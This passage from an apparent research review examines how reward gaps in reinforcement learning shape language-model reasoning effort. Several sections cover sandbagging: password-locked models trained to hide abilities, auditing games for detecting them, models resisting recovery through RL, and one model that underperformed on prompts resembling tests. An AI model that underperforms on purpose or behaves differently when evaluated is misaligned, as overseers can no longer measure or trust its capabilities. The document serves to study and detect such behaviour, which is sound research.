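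Their remedy is to ask participants for their own answer and, optionally, for the answers that less careful people would give. This assumes that someone who has read an essay closely can also guess what a hasty reader would say. The mechanism can then give a separate reward for information that the hasty answers don't contain. In the essay example, the information that two quality judgments share falls from 0.013 to about 0.008 once the mechanism accounts for a judgment of style. The designer can multiply this reward to make careful reading worthwhile, but that also multiplies its noise.

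## Models that save effort or hide an ability

A model that can solve a hard problem by reasoning at length may instead answer at once and get it wrong. It may have learned that long reasoning earns no extra reward. It may give the same default answer to almost everything, like a forecaster who repeats the base rate. Or it may be sandbagging, which means performing below its ability on purpose or because someone trained it to. The remedy depends on the cause, but the wrong answer looks the same in each case. A larger reward gap can make reasoning worthwhile, but it can't reinforce good answers that the model never gives.

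### Reasoning that lowers the reward

A paid forecaster skips research that costs more than it earns her, but a language model loses no reward for writing more unless training includes a length penalty. Without one, a lack of extra reward wouldn't by itself make the model's reasoning shorter.

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, saw reasoning almost disappear without any such deduction. They trained two models with 3 billion parameters to write out their reasoning before answering. The reward was the log probability that the model then gave to a reference answer from the dataset:

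reward = log P(reference answer, given the question and the reasoning)

For example, reasoning that raises this probability from 10% to 20% adds ln 2, or about 0.69. Each update also trained the model directly to predict the reference answer. For comparison, the team trained the same models to predict the answers without reasoning. The table shows results for short-answer mathematics problems, long proofs and general instructions. The log probabilities are averages per token, and higher is better.

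| Model and task | Reasoning before training (tokens) | Reasoning after training (tokens) | Log probability, trained with reasoning | Log probability, trained without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mathematics | 327 | 299 | −0.79 | −0.97 |
| Qwen, mathematics | 222 | 381 | −0.44 | −0.69 |
| Llama, proofs | 474 | 9 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Qwen, proofs | 226 | 5 | −1.02 | −1.02 |
| Llama, instructions | 134 | 14 | −0.94 | −0.94 |
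| Qwen, instructions | 84 | 17 | −0.89 | −0.89 |

An empty reasoning section counts as 5 tokens because of its formatting, so the models stopped reasoning almost completely on proofs and instructions. On mathematics, reasoning shrank at first and then recovered. Reasoning clearly helped there, since Llama solved 43% of the problems after training with it and 14% after training without it.

The early shortening happened because the gap was negative, not because it was small. Kwiatkowski and colleagues took 100 problems from each dataset and had the untrained models write 1,000 pieces of reasoning for each problem. Within a given problem, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower probability of the reference answer, for both mathematics and proofs. When they pooled all the proofs, the correlation became slightly positive. But training compares answers to the same problem, so the correlation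 within each problem is the one that matters.

A second reward used the probability of the reference answer instead of its logarithm, which made the gap practically zero on proofs. At an average log-probability of −1.29 per token, a 200-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹², so all reasoning earned almost nothing. The reasoning on proofs stayed at 470 tokens for Llama and 225 for Qwen. On general instructions, the reasoning did shrink under this reward, probably because some reference answers are short enough to earn a noticeable reward.

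The team then tried to remove the advantage of short reasoning by deducting a little reward for every token below a minimum length. They set the deduction to roughly cancel what the models had gained by shortening their reasoning early in training. This kept the reasoning longer, but the reference answers became less probable. A stronger KL penalty had the same effect.

Before reinforcement learning began, they also gave Llama practice at predicting reference proofs after its own reasoning. Its reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but its results only matched those of training without reasoning, which brought the negative gap to about zero. Part of the gap therefore arose because Llama was not used to answering after a passage of reasoning.

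Kwiatkowski and colleagues cannot fully explain why reasoning didn't help on proofs. Good long reasoning may take longer to learn, or a model may do enough hidden computation while writing a long answer. In an earlier study with a similar reward and about ten times as much training, reasoning eventually helped with long answers, so the gap may become positive if training lasts long enough.

### When reasoning shrinks although it helps

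*LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (Dong, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that training shortened reasoning even on a task where reasoning had helped. They trained models to make yes/no judgments for Netflix, such as whether a user's query is sensitive. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a macro-F1 score, which gives the "yes" and "no" cases equal weight, of 0.805 with reasoning and 0.748 without. GRPO with a reward for correct labels cut the reasoning from about 300 tokens to 170 and lowered the score to 0.749.

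They attribute this to direct guesses improving faster during training than reasoned answers, and earning as much or more with fewer tokens. The token savings can't have mattered, since the reward didn't depend on length. Faster improvement could have made the reward gap negative partway through training, though the final scores can't confirm it. The model may also have drifted towards the more common label, which could raise the share of correct labels, which the reward depends on, while lowering macro-F1. In that case, the model would have learned to give a default answer as well as to save effort.

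Dong and colleagues tried three ways to lengthen the reasoning:

| Reward added | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 170 | 0.749 |
| More for every extra token | 8,192 | 0.210 |
| A penalty for falling short of a target length | about 990 | 0.760 |
| More for every extra token below a target, if the answer is right | about 980 | 0.851 |

With the first of these additions, the model wrote nonsense until it reached the length limit. With the penalty, it wrote coherent filler and then guessed. It produced useful reasoning only with the bonus for right answers.

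The formula for that bonus doesn't fully explain its success. Suppose the full bonus is 0.2, reasoning is right 80% of the time and a guess is right 75% of the time. Reasoning then earns 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, and filler of the same length followed by a guess earns 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.90. The gap is 0.06, compared with 0.05 under the length penalty. This small change seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between scores of 0.760 and 0.851.

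### Changing only the reward for skipping reasoning

The closest experiment to one that varies the reward gap alone and measures effort is by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 mathematics problems. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one earned 0, and any answer without reasoning earned a bonus δ. The gap is therefore

reward gap = accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without reasoning − δ

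With δ = 0.05, reasoning earns a higher reward only on problems where it raises the chance of a right answer by over 5 percentage points. The researchers changed only δ in the method and tested the models on MATH500, a set of school competition problems, and on the harder AIME 2024.

| Bonus for skipping | MATH500: reasoning skipped | MATH500: accuracy | AIME: reasoning skipped | AIME: accuracy |
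|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 86.0% | 0.2% | 34.8% |
| 0.01 | 67.0% | 82.4% | 19.8% | 32.5% |
| 0.02 | 62.6% | 83.4% | 21.3% | 31.3% |
| 0.05 | 76.8% | 82.0% | 40.4% | 31.0% |
| 0.075 | 84.2% | 80.2% | 64.2% | 29.2% |
| 0.1 | 90.4% | 78.2% | 83.5% | 26.7% |

Small changes in the reward gap strongly affected how often the model reasoned. On AIME, raising the bonus for skipping reasoning from 0 to 0.1 increased the share of answers without reasoning from almost zero to more than 80%, even though reasoning had raised the original model's accuracy from 14.0% to 29.4%. Many easier problems don't need reasoning, however. In a separate test, a larger model did about as well without it on the three easiest of five difficulty levels.

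The model sometimes skipped more reasoning than the reward justified. On MATH500, the model trained with a bonus of 0.1 would earn 0.782 + 0.1 × 0.904 = 0.872 under its own reward. The model trained with no bonus would earn 0.910 under the same reward, because its higher accuracy is worth more than the bonuses it misses. On AIME, the two are almost equal, at 0.351 and 0.348. Perhaps the model couldn't reliably tell which problems needed reasoning. But there is only one result for each bonus, and AIME has 30 problems.

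*When2Think* (2026) also varies a bonus for answering directly and reports that larger bonuses tended to lower accuracy, probably because the model stopped reasoning on hard problems that needed it.

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues also depended on which answers were sampled. The original model almost always reasoned, so ordinary GRPO had no direct answers to reinforce and never taught it to skip reasoning. Zhang and colleagues therefore forced half of the sampled answers to start without reasoning.

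### Long reasoning that ignores the question

A model can also write a lot and still fall back on a default, as in the template collapse described by Wang and colleagues. They split the variety in a model's reasoning into two parts with an identity from information theory:

total variety = information about the prompt + variety within each prompt

With 64 equally likely prompts, the first term is at most ln 64, or 4.16 nats. It falls to zero when the reasoning is completely generic, but the second term can stay high, so long or varied reasoning does not show that a model is working on the question.

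A small reward gap could contribute to a model saving effort or hiding an ability. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the task reward's gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards. If the gap is the only source of variation in the rewards, making it ten times smaller makes this upper limit ten times smaller. But their experiments sorted prompts by reward variance, which also depends on chance and on how often the model gives each kind of answer, so they don't isolate the effect of the gap.

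### Recovering a hidden ability

Researchers usually study sandbagging by creating it deliberately. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes this from underperformance that emerges from a model's own learned objectives. Deliberately trained models are convenient because researchers know what ability each one is hiding.

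In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

Retraining on good example answers worked quickly on tasks with long answers, and a single example often recovered most of the ability to write code or solve mathematics problems. Explanations of errors in code also improved quickly, but stayed below the level reached with the password. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution. When the examples came from a weaker model, the retrained models did better than that model but usually stayed well below their full ability.

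The ability also returned on problems unlike the training examples. Training on one area of mathematics restored performance in others, and training on either mathematics or code helped with the other. This mostly worked even when each area had its own password.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried retraining without examples, using a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This recovered most of the ability to write code and explain errors, but it worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model almost never gave a right answer.

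One of their methods shows why. In each of 50 rounds, the model gave one answer to each of 640 problems, and the researchers trained it on the 64 highest-scoring answers. If 10% of the answers are right, all 64 training examples can be right. If 1% are right, about 6 of the 64 are right, which is still ten times the original share. If only 0.1% are right, more than half of the rounds contain no right answer.

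The reward gap between a right and a wrong answer is 1 in all three cases. The method uses only the order of the scores, so a gap of 0.001 would have had the same effect. The poor result on mathematics therefore came from a lack of good answers to reinforce, not from a small gap.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained some models to produce random text when a password was missing. Training on example answers restored these models' abilities almost as efficiently as in less extreme tests. Training with rewards generally didn't restore them, because random text is almost never a right answer. Training first on a few mediocre examples often made the reward training work faster.

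Graded rewards, such as a language model's rating of the code, also sped up learning slightly. But they changed both the size of the reward gaps and which answers ranked highest. On code, they eventually lowered performance because the highest-rated programs weren't always correct.

All of these models learned to hide an ability they already had, which may make that ability easier to recover. In a small artificial task, models that learned to underperform from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples for recovery.

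### Telling hidden ability from missing ability

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could identify such models without knowing how they had been trained. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and a second team tried to identify which ones did. The second team classified only one of the five correctly by reading answers, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified two correctly once it could also retrain the models.

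One correct example from the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so an improvement after retraining doesn't prove that a model was hiding an ability. Examples from tasks on which the models weren't underperforming had little effect. In the earlier study, examples from one area improved performance in others, but that model was underperforming in all of them. A model that already does its best on a task may have nothing to unlearn from examples of it. Taylor and colleagues warn that models which sandbag for their own reasons may be harder to restore than password-locked ones.

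Reinforcement learning is less dependable than training on examples. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploration Hacking* that some models trained to underperform kept underperforming throughout reinforcement learning.

Evidence on recovery with weak or noisy feedback is limited. The peer-prediction training by Qiu and colleagues restored most of a deceptive model's accuracy, but it used only the order of the scores, so it can't show how large the reward gap had to be.

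*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with three kinds of weak feedback, including a small training set and majority votes in place of known answers. The model learned substantially only if it had first trained on written reasoning rather than final answers alone, and it did best with extra training on text from the subject as well. The results are about preparing a model to learn from weak feedback. They don't address how to undo sandbagging, because the model wasn't hiding an ability.

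### Could a small gap cause sandbagging?

There seems to be no experiment that varies only the size of the reward gap and measures sandbagging. The password-locked models underperformed because they imitated weak answers, so a small reward gap wasn't the cause. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) includes a model that learned through GRPO to underperform when the prompt contained signs of a test. This implies that the gap was reversed on those prompts, with worse answers earning more reward.

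In theory, a small positive gap shouldn't teach a model to hide an ability, because good answers still earn slightly more. But it might not undo existing hiding. Suppose a locked model gives good answers 100 times less often than weak ones, and training penalizes departures from this starting point with β = 0.05. Good answers would then need a reward gap of 0.23 to become as common as weak ones. An accurate checker that awards 1 or 0 gives a gap close to 1. A poor checker with a Youden's index of 0.2 would leave good answers a little over half as common as weak ones, and an index of 0.02 would leave them about 67 times rarer.

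Researchers could test the effect of the gap's size directly by training several copies of the same password-locked model on a task where it already gives some good answers. They would multiply the right-or-wrong reward by a different factor for each copy, such as 1, 0.1 or 0.01, and keep the KL penalty the same. They would have to leave out reward standardisation, because it would cancel the differences in scale. If the ability returned with the larger rewards but not the smaller ones, the size of the gap would be the cause.
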